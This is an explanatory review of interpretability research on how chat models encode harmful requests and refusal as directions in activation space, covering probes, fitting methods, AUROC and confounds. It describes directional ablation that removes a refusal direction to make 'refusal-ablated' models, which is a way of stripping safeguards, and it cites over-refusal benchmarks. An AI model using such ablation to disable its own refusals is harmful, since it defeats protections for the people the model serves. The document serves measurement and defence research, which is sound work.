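# How language models represent harmful requests and refusal: directions, boundaries and the cost of removing them

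## What it means for a model to represent harm as a direction

Chat models, the large language models behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, answer most requests and refuse some. Developers first train these models to continue text, then to follow instructions and refuse requests that could cause harm. Since 2023, researchers in interpretability (the study of what neural networks compute internally) have looked for what inside the model corresponds to these refusals. The numbers a model computes for a request can be treated as a point in a space with many dimensions. If harmful and harmless requests land in different parts of that space, a single direction through it may capture much of the difference. It is harder to establish whether that direction causes refusals or only accompanies them.

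*On Prompt-Driven Safeguarding for Large Language Models* (Zheng, Yin and colleagues, 2024) introduces a set of requests that includes "How to construct a sturdy bridge over a river?" and "How to construct a false narrative to deceive others?" The two share a format and a verb, but a chat model will normally answer the first and may well refuse the second. The model's weights, the numbers fixed by training, are the same in both cases, so the replies differ because of how the model processes the two texts. Some of that difference must exist before the reply begins, since the first words of a reply often show whether it is a refusal.

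### From a request to an activation

A model receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a list of numbers, a few thousand of them in a mid-sized model, and passes these lists through a stack of layers. The list for one token at one layer is an activation. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, describe the layers of a transformer, the standard design for language models, as reading from and adding to a shared running vector for each token, the residual stream. Leaving out some rescaling, the update at layer ℓ is

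h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + a(ℓ) + m(ℓ)

where h is the residual stream, a is the output of the attention component, which brings in information from other tokens, and m is the output of a component called an MLP, which transforms each token's vector on its own. Because every layer only adds, the residual stream at any depth equals the token's starting vector plus everything that earlier components have written. An experimenter can therefore add a vector of their own at some layer, or take one away, and let the later layers carry on from there.

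Software wraps every request to a chat model in a chat template: a marker that opens the user's turn, the user's text, then markers that close that turn and open the model's. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, call everything in the template after the user's text the post-instruction tokens. These tokens are identical for every request, but their activations differ, because attention lets each position draw on all the positions before it. The last instruction token, which is the final token of the user's own text, also draws on everything before it. Both places can carry information about the whole request, so researchers have to choose where to measure.

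In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) compared how often models refused openly harmful requests with and without the post-instruction tokens, which close the chat template after the request. Removing these tokens lowered the refusal rate from 100% to 85.3% in Llama 2 Chat 7B and from 96.0% to 58.9% in Llama 3 Instruct 8B. The models had the entire request in both cases, so part of what produces a refusal seems to form only as the model processes the closing tokens.

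### Projection and cosine similarity

A direction is a vector of length one in activation space. The dot product of an activation and a direction, calculated by multiplying their matching entries and adding the results, measures how strongly the direction is present in the activation. Because the direction has length one, the dot product is the projection, the distance that the activation extends along that direction.

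Suppose activations have only two dimensions and the direction is (0.6, 0.8). An activation of (4, 3) has a projection of 4 × 0.6 + 3 × 0.8 = 4.8, and an activation of (4, −3) has a projection of 2.4 − 2.4 = 0. Both activations have length 5 and the same first entry, but only the first has a component along the direction. If the projection tracked harm, a threshold of 2 would label the first activation harmful and the second harmless.

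Cosine similarity divides the dot product by the lengths of both vectors, so it ranges from −1 to 1 and depends only on the angle between them. For the activation (4, 3), it is 4.8 / 5 = 0.96. Doubling the activation to (8, 6) doubles the projection to 9.6 but leaves the cosine at 0.96. Researchers use projections to score prompts and cosines to compare directions, for example to test whether harm and refusal share the same direction. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) points out that even randomly chosen concepts are nearly perpendicular in spaces with many dimensions, so a low cosine alone is weak evidence of anything special about the pair.

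### The linear representation hypothesis

The linear representation hypothesis is that models represent concepts, such as harm, as directions. The arithmetic alone does not guarantee this. In the version that Barez and colleagues give, a direction represents a concept if the projection onto it approximately measures how strongly the concept is present, and if adding or subtracting the direction changes the model's behaviour accordingly. The strong form of the hypothesis is that models represent all concepts this way, and the weak form is that they represent some this way.

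Lee and colleagues collect several counterexamples to the strong form, including language models that represent the days of the week and the months of the year in a circle, which no single direction can capture. The weak form is almost impossible to refute, because a defender can always reply that a concept that fails the test was never one of the "some". Lee and colleagues therefore argue that such a claim is testable only when it specifies the model, the place in the model, the concept and the data. Their best example is a small model trained on the board game Othello. Linear classifiers that looked for black and white discs in its activations were right only 62–75% of the time. When the researchers looked instead for "my" discs and "your" discs, accuracy reached 99%, which showed that the model had represented the board linearly all along, but in terms nobody had tried at first.

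A set of prompts labelled harmful reflects one definition of harm among many, so a direction that fits those labels in one model at one layer is evidence only for that definition, model and layer. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) makes a related theoretical criticism, treating the hypothesis as a family of claims that differ in which representations they count as equivalent. Much of the field leaves these points unsettled. Lee and colleagues counted 447 new papers using the phrase "linear representation hypothesis" in 2025, and found that a substantial fraction of the literature assumes the hypothesis to justify a method. Barez and colleagues regard it as a useful approximation that holds in some settings, which is about as much as the evidence supports.

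### Prediction and causation

The usual first test for a direction is a linear probe, a classifier that computes a weighted sum of an activation's values and compares it with a threshold. The weights form a vector, so every linear probe picks out a direction. If a probe sorts new prompts correctly, the activations contain information that correlates with the label. In *Probing Classifiers*, Belinkov (2021) asked whether the model uses that information, which the probe's accuracy alone doesn't show.

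A probe may predict the harm label well even when the model does not use a representation of harm. The information may be left over from earlier processing and unused by later layers. The probe may also have learned something correlated with the label. Harmful prompts in a test set might be shorter than the harmless ones, or more often phrased as commands, and a probe that detects length or phrasing would then score well as a probe for harm. A sufficiently flexible probe can even fit noise. One way to check for this is to train the same kind of probe on randomly assigned labels and compare its performance with that on the real ones. A filter that flags harmful requests only needs the information to be present and reliable, but an explanation of refusal also requires evidence that the model uses it.

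An intervention tests whether the model uses a direction by changing the activation and watching the output. Directional ablation removes the activation's component along the direction while the model runs and leaves everything perpendicular to it unchanged. For an activation of (4, 3) and a direction of (0.6, 0.8), this means subtracting 4.8 times the direction, which leaves (1.12, −0.84). If refusals become rarer, the model was relying on something along that direction. Activation addition instead adds the vector where it was weak, to see whether refusals appear. Arditi and colleagues ran both tests on refusal in 2024, and most later work on the subject starts from their experiment.

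*How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (Canby, Davies and colleagues, 2024) describes two ways interventions can fail, both reported in earlier work. An intervention can be incomplete, so that the model still recovers the property the experimenter meant to erase. It can also damage other properties that correlate with the target, in which case the change in behaviour may have little to do with the target. Barez and colleagues add that unchanged behaviour after a removal does not prove the information was unused, because the model may hold a second copy or compute the same thing in another way. They use refusal to illustrate a further limit, which is that a direction that steers a model towards or away from refusing may not be the only structure that does so. A successful intervention therefore shows that a direction matters for the behaviour, but not how much else matters.

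### The models, the prompts and the count

This research often uses three kinds of model. A base model has learned only to continue text. An instruction-tuned model (also called a chat or instruct model) has had further training to follow requests and refuse some of them. A refusal-ablated model ("abliterated" in some papers) is an instruction-tuned model from which someone has removed a refusal direction. Comparing a base model with its instruction-tuned version shows what the later training added. Comparing the instruction-tuned model with its refusal-ablated version shows what the removed direction did, including any effects besides refusal.

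The prompts come from a few public datasets. AdvBench, HarmBench and JailbreakBench supply harmful requests, which mostly state their aim openly. Arditi and colleagues tested on the 100 harmful instructions in JailbreakBench and 159 from HarmBench. The ordinary requests come from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions compiled for training models; a typical one asks for three health benefits of yoga. This contrast is convenient but rather too easy, since a request for help with a crime differs from a question about yoga in topic, vocabulary and tone as well as in harm. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) makes the task harder with 250 safe prompts of ten types that resemble unsafe ones in wording or subject, and 200 unsafe prompts for contrast. Zhao and colleagues use the example of a question about how to kill the lights in a room. A model that refuses this question is over-refusing,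 and a direction that scores it as harmful is probably tracking the word "kill".

Every claim that a direction affects refusal depends on counting refusals, and the two common ways of counting make different errors. The easier one, used by Arditi and colleagues and by Zhao and colleagues, scores a reply as a refusal if it contains at least one phrase from a fixed list, such as "I'm sorry" or "As an AI". On harmful prompts, Zheng and colleagues found that models refuse in many ways that no list covers, and that they sometimes open with a refusal phrase and then comply.

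Researchers can also detect refusals with a classifier, a second model that labels the reply, instead of matching phrases. Zheng and colleagues used Llama Guard, which Meta trained to label text as safe or unsafe, and counted a safe reply to a harmful prompt as a refusal. They judged that this worked fairly well in their setting. For harmless prompts, they went back to matching phrases, because a helpful answer and a refusal are both safe. The classifier method also fails when a reply is vague or garbled, as it can be after an intervention on activations. Such a reply contains nothing dangerous, so it counts as a refusal, while under phrase matching it counts as compliance because it contains no apology. Arditi and colleagues report both a refusal score and a safety score, and a result that shows up in only one of them deserves some suspicion.

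### Origins, 2023 to early 2024

The early work used models that are now several generations old. *Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2023) extracted a harmfulness direction from Vicuna-13B using 64 harmful instructions from AdvBench and 64 harmless ones from ShareGPT, a collection of user conversations. The direction classified held-out instructions with over 90% accuracy, and accuracy stayed above 90% when the researchers altered the harmful prompts so that Vicuna refused far fewer of them, only 16% in one condition. Requests could therefore still be classified as harmful from Vicuna's activations even when it complied with them, though the two sets of prompts came from such different sources that the direction may partly have reflected style. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2023) tested whether a direction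 could change behaviour. The researchers averaged the differences between activations on paired answers to multiple-choice questions, one answer showing a behaviour and the other its opposite, and added the resulting vector while the model ran. Refusal was one of seven behaviours they tried. In Llama 2 Chat 13B, the average probability of the refusing answer over 50 test questions was 0.78 without intervention, 0.86 with the vector added and 0.56 with it subtracted. Zheng and colleagues later controlled for style by pairing 100 harmful queries with 100 harmless ones that used the same verbs and were nearly equal in length. A straight boundary still largely separated the two groups in eight chat models of about 7 billion parameters, including an early Mistral model that complied with 65% of the harmful queries when it had no safety instructions. Adding such instructions did not noticeably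 sharpen the separation in any of the models, but it shifted both kinds of query towards the region where refusals are more likely.

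## How a boundary between harmful and harmless prompts is located

Researchers collect harmful and harmless prompts, record an activation for each one, and find a direction along which the two groups differ. They then choose a threshold and count a prompt as harmful if its activation's projection onto that direction exceeds the threshold. The boundary is the set of points whose projection equals the threshold. It is a line in two dimensions and a flat surface, or hyperplane, in a real model. Each step involves choices that readers cannot infer from a published accuracy figure, and some of these choices change the direction.

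### Prompts and token positions

Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, fitted directions to 100 harmful prompts from AdvBench and 100 harmless ones from Alpaca, used another 50 of each to choose a layer, and kept the rest for the final test. That test also included HarmBench, JailbreakBench and the safe prompts of XSTest, none of which were used for fitting. Separate prompts are needed because a direction can fit incidental features of the prompts used to find it, and picking the best layer by its score on the test prompts will overstate the result.

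A prompt produces one activation per token at every layer, and the researcher has to reduce these to a single vector. Arditi and colleagues took the activation at one post-instruction token. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, averaged the last eight tokens of the prompt and left out the chat template so that base and chat models would receive identical text. Llorente-Saguer's main rule was max-pooling, which keeps the largest value that each entry of the vector reaches at any token. For two tokens with activations (1, 5) and (4, 2), the result is (4, 5), a vector the model did not compute at either token. In four instruction-tuned models, Llorente-Saguer found that max-pooling and the last template token gave directions about 73° apart at the same layer.

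The wording of the prompts can also change the direction. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026) tested this for a different concept, whether a model registers that someone is evaluating it, by wrapping identical tasks in 36 combinations of framings. Two directions from the same combination, computed on different tasks, had a cosine similarity of 0.9995. The average was only 0.37 for directions from different combinations, although all of them were supposed to capture the same concept. Nobody seems to have run this experiment on harm, but the method for finding the direction is the same.

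### Fitting the direction

The simplest method is the difference in means. If μ₊ is the average harmful activation and μ₋ the average harmless one, then

w = (μ₊ − μ₋) / ‖μ₊ − μ₋‖

where the double bars denote length. Suppose three harmful prompts have activations (3, 1), (5, 1) and (4, 4), and three harmless prompts have (1, 2), (0, −1) and (−1, −1). The means are (4, 2) and (0, 0), so the difference is (4, 2). Its length is about 4.47, and dividing by that gives the unit direction (0.894, 0.447). The harmful prompts project to 3.13, 4.92 and 5.37, and the harmless ones to 1.79, −0.45 and −1.34. A threshold halfway between the projected means, at 2.24, puts all six on the correct side. For an activation (x, y), the boundary is the line 2x + y = 5.

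This method ignores how each group spreads around its own average, and in the example both groups vary more in the second entry than in the first. Fisher's linear discriminant takes the spread into account:

w ∝ Σ⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋)

Here Σ is the within-class covariance matrix, which measures how much each entry varies around its class average and how the entries vary together. The formula gives the direction that maximises the distance between the projected means relative to the spread of the projections within each class. For the six points, the squared deviations add up to 4 in the first entry and 12 in the second, and the cross-products add up to 3. Inverting the matrix of these sums and multiplying by (4, 2) gives a vector proportional to (42, −4), or (0.995, −0.095) at length one. With this direction, the gap between the lowest harmful projection and the highest harmless one grows from 1.34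 to 2.09.

If the classes spread equally in every direction, Σ is a multiple of the identity matrix, so Σ⁻¹ only rescales the difference and the two methods give the same direction. They also agree when the difference lies along one of Σ's principal axes. The discriminant is best justified when both classes are Gaussian with the same covariance. *CausalGym* (2024), a benchmark for comparing such methods on linguistic tasks, states this assumption explicitly.

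Σ is difficult to use with language models. With 100 prompts per class, its rank is at most 198, but even the smallest model Llorente-Saguer tested has 896 dimensions, so Σ has no inverse. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) avoids this problem by reducing 2,304 dimensions to 200 before applying the correction. It uses the corrected direction only to measure accuracy, and uses the plain difference in means to trace how the model computes a concept.

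Logistic regression estimates the probability that an activation x comes from a harmful prompt as

p(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·x + b)))

and chooses w and b to minimise

−Σᵢ [yᵢ log p(xᵢ) + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − p(xᵢ))] + λ‖w‖²

In this formula, Σ denotes a sum over prompts, yᵢ is 1 for a harmful prompt and 0 for a harmless one, and λ sets the penalty on large weights. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) points out that this method learns from every training activation, whereas the difference in means depends only on two averages. It can therefore separate classes that the difference in means separates poorly. A few hundred prompts in several thousand dimensions are nearly always perfectly separable, so without the penalty the weights would grow indefinitely. As λ shrinks towards zero, the direction for the six points approaches (0.949, −0.316), which leaves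 the widest possible gap between the two classes and lies at 45° to the difference in means.

Researchers usually standardise the activations before fitting a logistic probe. They subtract each entry's mean and divide by its standard deviation, so that entries with large values do not dominate. Because the probe's weights then apply to the standardised values, *EmoRSS* (Miao, Ma and colleagues, 2026), a study of how emotional wording affects refusal, divided each weight by its entry's standard deviation to recover a direction in the model's own activation space.

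A researcher who intends to judge a direction by its AUROC can also optimise AUROC itself. AUROC is the share of harmful–harmless pairs in which the harmful prompt scores higher. Each pair is either right or wrong, so a small change to w usually leaves the count where it was and gives an optimiser nothing to follow. Llorente-Saguer replaced the count with a smooth function:

U(w) = (1 / n₊n₋) Σᵢ Σⱼ σ(w·(xᵢ − xⱼ)), with ‖w‖ = 1

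The index i runs over the n₊ harmful prompts and j over the n₋ harmless ones. The logistic function σ rises from 0 to 1 as the harmful prompt's lead over the harmless one grows. Llorente-Saguer started from the difference in means and adjusted w in small steps to increase U. Across 12 models, the final direction was on average only 9° from the starting one.

| Method, applied to the six points | Direction | Angle from difference in means | Gap between classes |
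|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | (0.894, 0.447) | 0° | 1.34 |
| Fisher's linear discriminant | (0.995, −0.095) | 32° | 2.09 |
| Logistic regression, penalty near zero | (0.949, −0.316) | 45° | 2.21 |
| Leading principal component of the harmless points | (0.472, 0.882) | 35° | 0.06 |

A researcher may want a direction that describes how harmful and harmless prompts differ, rather than the one that best separates them. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) calls a linear probe's direction a filter, because a concept is easiest to read along it. The difference in means is a pattern, the direction in which activations move when the concept changes. In the example, harmful prompts average 2 units higher than harmless ones in the second entry. Fisher's discriminant still gives that entry a small negative weight, because the two entries vary together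 within each class and subtracting a little of the second cancels some of the noise in the first. Reading those weights as a description of harm would wrongly suggest that harm lowers the second entry.

The distinction also affects interventions. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) found that the difference in means classified true and false statements about as accurately as logistic regression, but its directions had more influence on the model's output. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) uses the term "dead weight" for a direction that a probe weights heavily, although changing it barely affects the output.

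### Principal components and angles

The last row of the table comes from principal component analysis, which ignores the harm labels and finds the direction in which a set of activations varies most. Among harmless prompts, that direction might reflect length or subject matter, and in the example it barely separates the two groups. Llorente-Saguer found that the leading component of the harmless activations lay on average 82° from the difference in means, close to the 88° for a random direction.

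Even when researchers run principal component analysis on harmful and harmless prompts together, the leading component matches the difference between the classes only if harm is the largest source of variation. Researchers often plot activations along the first two components. Harmful and harmless prompts that overlap in such a plot may still be cleanly separable along another direction.

A score can also use the angle between an activation and the direction, instead of the projection:

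θ(x) = arccos(x·w / ‖x‖)

Like cosine similarity, the angle ignores the activation's length. The points (3, 1) and (0.3, 0.1) both lie about 8° from the difference in means, but their projections are 3.13 and 0.31, on opposite sides of the threshold. Scoring by angle helps when length varies for reasons unrelated to harm, but hurts when length helps separate harmful from harmless prompts. Llorente-Saguer found that in three versions of a small Qwen2.5 model from Alibaba, projection scores fell below an AUROC of 0.80 across layers 2 to 20, while a direction fitted for angles stayed above 0.95. Angles also depend on the origin. Subtracting the same vector from every activation shifts all the projections equally and preserves their ranking, but it can reorder the angles.

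### Thresholds and error rates

Suppose we add another harmless prompt with the activation (4, 0). Its projection is 3.58, so the midpoint threshold of 2.24 misclassifies it as harmful. Raising the threshold to 4 corrects this error but misses the harmful prompt at 3.13. AUROC doesn't require choosing a threshold. There are now 3 × 4 = 12 pairs of one harmful and one harmless prompt, and the harmful prompt scores higher in 11 of them, so AUROC is 11/12, or 0.92. Before we added the new prompt, it was 9/9, or 1.

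The midpoint balances the two kinds of error only if the classes have equal spread. Suppose the direction and both means are the same as before, but the harmful projections are Gaussian around 4.47 with a standard deviation of 1, and the harmless ones are Gaussian around 0 with a standard deviation of 2. A threshold at the midpoint, 2.24, wrongly flags about 13% of harmless prompts and misses about 1% of harmful ones. Moving the threshold to 2.98 makes both error rates about 7%.

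Someone running a filter usually cares most about false alarms, because most requests are harmless. TPR at 1% FPR is the share of harmful prompts that score above a threshold that only 1% of harmless prompts exceed. For example, a test set might have 10 harmful prompts and 100 harmless ones. Four of the harmful prompts score above 6 and the other six score between 3 and 4. Of the harmless prompts, 95 score below 3 and five score between 5 and 6. The harmful prompt scores higher in 970 of the 1,000 possible pairs of one harmful and one harmless prompt, so the AUROC is 0.97. But a 1% FPR allows only one false alarm, so the threshold has to be above the scores of four of those five harmless prompts. Only 4 of the 10 harmful prompts exceed it, so TPR at 1% FPR is 0.40.

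This divergence is a general feature of high AUROC values. Tsatsos gives the relation for two Gaussian classes of equal spread whose means lie d′ standard deviations apart:

AUROC = Φ(d′ / √2)

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. Under the same assumptions, TPR at 1% FPR is Φ(d′ − 2.33). Raising d′ from 2 to 3 to 4 takes AUROC from 0.92 to 0.98 to 0.998, which looks like a small improvement, while TPR goes from 0.37 to 0.75 to 0.95. The stricter metric is also harder to estimate. Llorente-Saguer had 750 harmless test prompts, so the 1% threshold rested on the seven or eight that scored highest. For one Qwen2.5 model the estimated TPR was 0.65, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.55 to 0.74.

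A threshold that works on one dataset may fail on another even if the direction still ranks prompts reasonably well. Tsatsos trained probes on XSTest in four base models and set each threshold to catch 90% of XSTest's unsafe prompts. The same thresholds caught only 19% to 34% of toxic prompts from OR-Bench, a benchmark for over-refusal, because the OR-Bench prompts received lower scores overall. Logistic regression has a default threshold of zero, where the estimated probability of harm is one half, but that estimate reflects the training prompts and also needs checking on new data.

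### Choosing a layer by accuracy or by effect

The usual rule for choosing a layer is to fit a direction at each one, score them all on validation prompts and keep the layer with the highest AUROC. Often, many layers score almost equally well. Llorente-Saguer found AUROC above 0.92 from the early layers onward in three of four model families. Tsatsos applied a version of the rule to Llama 3.1 8B, and the chosen layer ranged from 12 to 23 depending on which group of prompts served as the test. Noël found similar instability for evaluation awareness, where resampling the test items moved the best layer across 26% of the network in the median case and 83% in the worst.

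Choosing the best layer also inflates the score, since even a meaningless direction will separate the prompts fairly well at one layer out of several dozen. To measure this, Noël rebuilt the directions from an earlier study of evaluation awareness with the labels randomly flipped and everything else unchanged. These directions reached 70% to 116% of the published scores, measured as distance from an AUROC of 0.5. A score from a layer search should therefore be compared with the scores of meaningless directions that went through the same search, because an AUROC of 0.5 is too low a baseline.

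Arditi and colleagues instead selected a direction by its effect on the model's behaviour. They computed a difference in means at every layer and post-instruction token, using 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts, and compared the candidates on 32 more of each. They looked for a direction that changed refusal both when removed and when added, and that otherwise barely changed the model's predictions on harmless prompts. They excluded the final layers, where a direction might only control the particular words that open a refusal. The selected layer varied from about a quarter of the way through Llama 2 70B to more than three-quarters of the way through Qwen 72B. As Llorente-Saguer notes, the calculation differs from that for a harm detector only in where the difference is measured and how the direction is selected.

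The two criteria can pick different directions because accuracy depends on what information is present at a layer, while the effect of an intervention depends on how later layers use it. In *Stories in Space* (2026), steering with probe weights at a single layer, chosen for accuracy, did not change the model's behaviour. The effect was measurable at that layer but faded within a few more. It reached the output when the researchers steered a range of layers. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) found no correlation between a probe's confidence on a medical case and the effect of steering on that case (r = −0.002).

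Information can be present in a model several layers before the layer where a linear probe works best. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) describes a concept that a small neural network could detect with 91% accuracy at layer 5, but a linear readout did not recover until layer 20.

Miao and colleagues tested a direction for refusal itself. They trained a logistic probe at each layer to distinguish requests the model refused from requests it answered, chose the layer with the highest AUROC, and added that probe's direction while the model ran. In Llama 3.1 8B, this raised refusals of benign requests from 17.2% to 24.0%, while adding a random direction lowered them to 15.6%. In Qwen3 8B, adding either the probe's direction or a random one raised the rate from 6.3% to 8.9%, and subtracting either one raised it to 8.3%. The probe's direction in Qwen shifted the model's first word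 towards refusal somewhat more than the random one, so it may not be completely inert. Miao and colleagues conclude that the direction causally controls refusal. That is a fair reading of the Llama results but not of the Qwen results, at least at the strength they tested.

### When the prompts differ in more than harm

In the standard datasets, harmful and harmless prompts also differ in punctuation, wording and length. Every AdvBench prompt in Llorente-Saguer's data ended with a full stop and almost no Alpaca prompt did, so punctuation alone separated the two sets with an AUROC above 0.99. Llorente-Saguer removed the final punctuation before fitting anything. Noël found that a classifier using counts of each word separated the harmful and harmless instructions used by Arditi and colleagues with an AUROC of 0.993, and that length alone gave 0.799.

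Neither text-only classifier had access to a model's activations. If a simple classifier does as well as the probe, the probe's accuracy is no evidence that the model represents anything deeper than vocabulary. Nor does it prove that the model represents only vocabulary, because harmful requests tend to mention harmful things, and a model that understood them perfectly would also respond to those words. The comparison is most informative on prompts where the alarming words appear in both classes. On XSTest, the best of Tsatsos's text-only classifiers scored 0.728, and length was useless at 0.508.

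Editing the prompts is a more direct check. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) replaced the harmful content of malicious prompts with something innocent while keeping the grammar and length, so that a request for instructions to make a weapon became a request about bread. Probes trained on the original prompts still classed 63% to 92% of the edited ones as malicious. After GPT-4o paraphrased the edited prompts, the probes correctly classed 83% to 100% of them as benign. The probes' classifications evidently depended heavily on how the instructions were phrased, although GPT-4o's paraphrases may have had a recognisable style of their own.

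Tests on new sources reveal confounds that researchers did not anticipate. Wang and colleagues trained probes that were over 98% accurate on unseen prompts from the training sources but recognised at most 30.5% of HarmBench prompts as harmful. They took this as evidence that the probes had learned superficial patterns. However, HarmBench contains only harmful prompts, so the figure depends on the threshold as well as the direction, and Tsatsos's results show how far a threshold can shift between datasets. Determining whether the direction or the threshold is at fault also requires harmless prompts from new sources and a metric such as AUROC that does not depend on one threshold.

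How researchers split their data can also hide a shortcut. XSTest contrasts a question about killing a Python process with one about killing a person. If one is in the training set and the other in the test set, the probe has already been trained on the test prompt's unusual vocabulary. Tsatsos therefore held out each type of safe prompt together with its unsafe contrasts. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026), which concerns demographic bias, similarly holds out sentence templates and keeps matched pairs together.

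Other controls change the training data. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) matched the length distributions of its two classes and removed telltale fields such as "Answer:". It also trained on data containing every combination of format and label, so that format no longer predicted the label. Matched pairs control for more, because subtraction removes whatever the two prompts share. If a harmless prompt's activation is s and its harmful partner's is s + h, subtracting the first from the second leaves only h. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) computes a difference in means on paired data for this reason. The method works only to the extent that the partners share everything except harm. If they also differ in tone, the result will include tone.

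Training a probe on shuffled labels, the usual check against fitting noise, does not rule out any of these confounds. Shuffling breaks the label's link to punctuation as well as to harm, so a probe that reads only punctuation would still pass. *CG-Probes* (2026), which studies patients' questions about their health, therefore adds a second test. It holds the topic constant and compares how far the projection moves when an edit changes the property of interest with how far it moves when a paraphrase preserves that property. For two properties, the edits moved the projection 3.7 and 6.2 times as far as the paraphrases did.

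## How cleanly harmful and harmless prompts separate

On standard test sets, a single direction separates harmful prompts from harmless ones very well, at least in small models. Llorente-Saguer tested 12 models with 0.5 to 1.3 billion parameters: a base, an instruction-tuned and a refusal-ablated model from each of the Qwen2.5, Qwen3.5, Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3 families. The directions were computed from 100 harmful AdvBench prompts and 100 harmless Alpaca prompts, with activations max-pooled over all tokens. The prompts had no chat template because base models don't have one. The direction optimised for AUROC averaged 0.982 on the test prompts and detected 79.7% of the harmful ones at a 1% false-alarm rate. The difference in means had a similar AUROC of 0.975 but detected only 70.6% of harmful prompts at the same false-alarm rate.

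The table gives the optimised direction's AUROC for each model, followed by its TPR at 1% FPR.

| Family | Base | Instruction-tuned | Refusal-ablated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5B | 0.987 / 0.836 | 0.988 / 0.834 | 0.981 / 0.718 |
| Qwen3.5, 0.8B | 0.987 / 0.840 | 0.979 / 0.794 | 0.974 / 0.754 |
| Llama 3.2, 1B | 0.980 / 0.819 | 0.988 / 0.857 | 0.991 / 0.894 |
| Gemma 3, 1B | 0.970 / 0.713 | 0.981 / 0.766 | 0.980 / 0.742 |

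Llorente-Saguer repeated the test on Qwen3.5 models with 2, 4 and 9 billion parameters. The difference in means reached an AUROC of at least 0.979 in all nine cases, so within that family the separation is not limited to tiny models.

### How hard the test was

Of the 670 harmful test prompts, 370 came from AdvBench, which also supplied the harmful prompts for fitting. The other 300 came from HarmBench and JailbreakBench, which Llorente-Saguer had held out from fitting. Against ordinary Alpaca prompts, the optimised direction caught 86.7% of the AdvBench prompts at a 1% false alarm rate, but only 59.6% of HarmBench and 65.0% of JailbreakBench. AUROC fell much less, from 0.992 to about 0.96. For harmful requests from a new source, 60–65% is probably a better estimate of the detection rate than 79.7%.

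The full stops that distinguished AdvBench prompts cannot explain these scores, because Llorente-Saguer had removed all final punctuation. Also, none of the prompts from the withheld sources, HarmBench and JailbreakBench, originally ended in punctuation, so a detector that relied on full stops would have failed on them.

Differences in vocabulary are harder to remove. In Noël's test, a classifier using only word counts nearly separated a similar pair of datasets, but Llorente-Saguer's baselines do not include such a classifier. They do include perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is under the model. Its score never exceeded 0.667, so harmful prompts do not differ from harmless ones simply by being more unusual text.

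Random directions scored between 0.54 and 0.74, after Llorente-Saguer reversed any score below 0.5. Prompt length may partly explain these scores. Under max-pooling, extra tokens at the end of a prompt can raise an entry but never lower it, so even a random direction could reflect some of the resulting difference between long and short prompts.

XSTest's safe prompts were easier to tell from harmful ones than Alpaca's prompts were, with average AUROCs from 0.975 to 0.998 depending on the harmful source. This is surprising because the XSTest prompts contain alarming words, which ought to make them the hardest to distinguish. *The Geometry of Harmful Intent* (2026), Llorente-Saguer's earlier study of six small models, found the same ordering with a different scoring method, which reached 1.000 against XSTest and 0.937 to 0.964 against ordinary prompts.

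The likely reason is that both studies compared XSTest's safe prompts with harmful prompts from other datasets. XSTest's prompts are largely short questions, while AdvBench's are instructions, so sentence form may help to separate them. Tsatsos compared the safe prompts with XSTest's own unsafe ones, which have the same form and much of the same vocabulary. The AUROC was 0.878 to 0.931 in four larger base models, even though the probes had been trained on other XSTest prompts. The models and the pooling also differed, so the gap can't be attributed to form alone. Still, it suggests that the near-perfect scores overstate how well a direction distinguishes alarming but harmless requests from harmful ones.

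Tsatsos then applied the same probes to OR-Bench, a set of prompts written by other authors. AUROC fell to between 0.669 and 0.840, while a classifier that used only the text scored 0.640. At their default threshold, the probes flagged at most 3% of ordinary Alpaca instructions but 29% to 42% of the harmless OR-Bench prompts that sound harmful, so they evidently respond in part to how harmful a request sounds.

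### Separation without refusal training

Base models, which have not yet been trained to refuse, separate harmful and harmless prompts about as well as chat models do. In Llorente-Saguer's results, the base models' AUROCs range from 0.970 to 0.987. This suggests that the signal comes mostly from pretraining. A model can better predict text about fraud, poisons and burglary if it represents those subjects, and perhaps also the disapproval that often surrounds them.

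Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *How Alignment and Jailbreak Work*, trained a linear classifier and a small neural network to distinguish harmful from harmless prompts using the last token's activation at each layer. They tested base and chat models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. In both kinds of model, accuracy approached 80% after the first layer and passed 95% a few layers later. They concluded that models learn ethical concepts during pretraining and that safety training connects those concepts to refusals.

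The evidence from Zhou and colleagues is equally consistent with the weaker claim that their classifiers detect words typical of harmful prompts. As a control, they showed that the classifiers did little better than chance on the last token's embedding, the vector it has before any layer has run. But that embedding identifies only the last token. The first attention layer gives the classifier its first access to the rest of the prompt, including any telltale words, so accuracy could jump there either because the model recognises harm or because the classifier can now use those words.

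Wang and colleagues found that probes also fail similarly on base and instruction-tuned models. Their probes were over 99% accurate on familiar sources in both versions of three models. On the held-out AdvBench dataset, they recognised only 33% to 47% of prompts as harmful in the base models and 34% to 43% in the instruction-tuned ones. Some of that drop may come from the probes' threshold rather than their direction. Still, if both versions carry the same information about wording, a probe that relies on wording will succeed or fail on the same sources in both.

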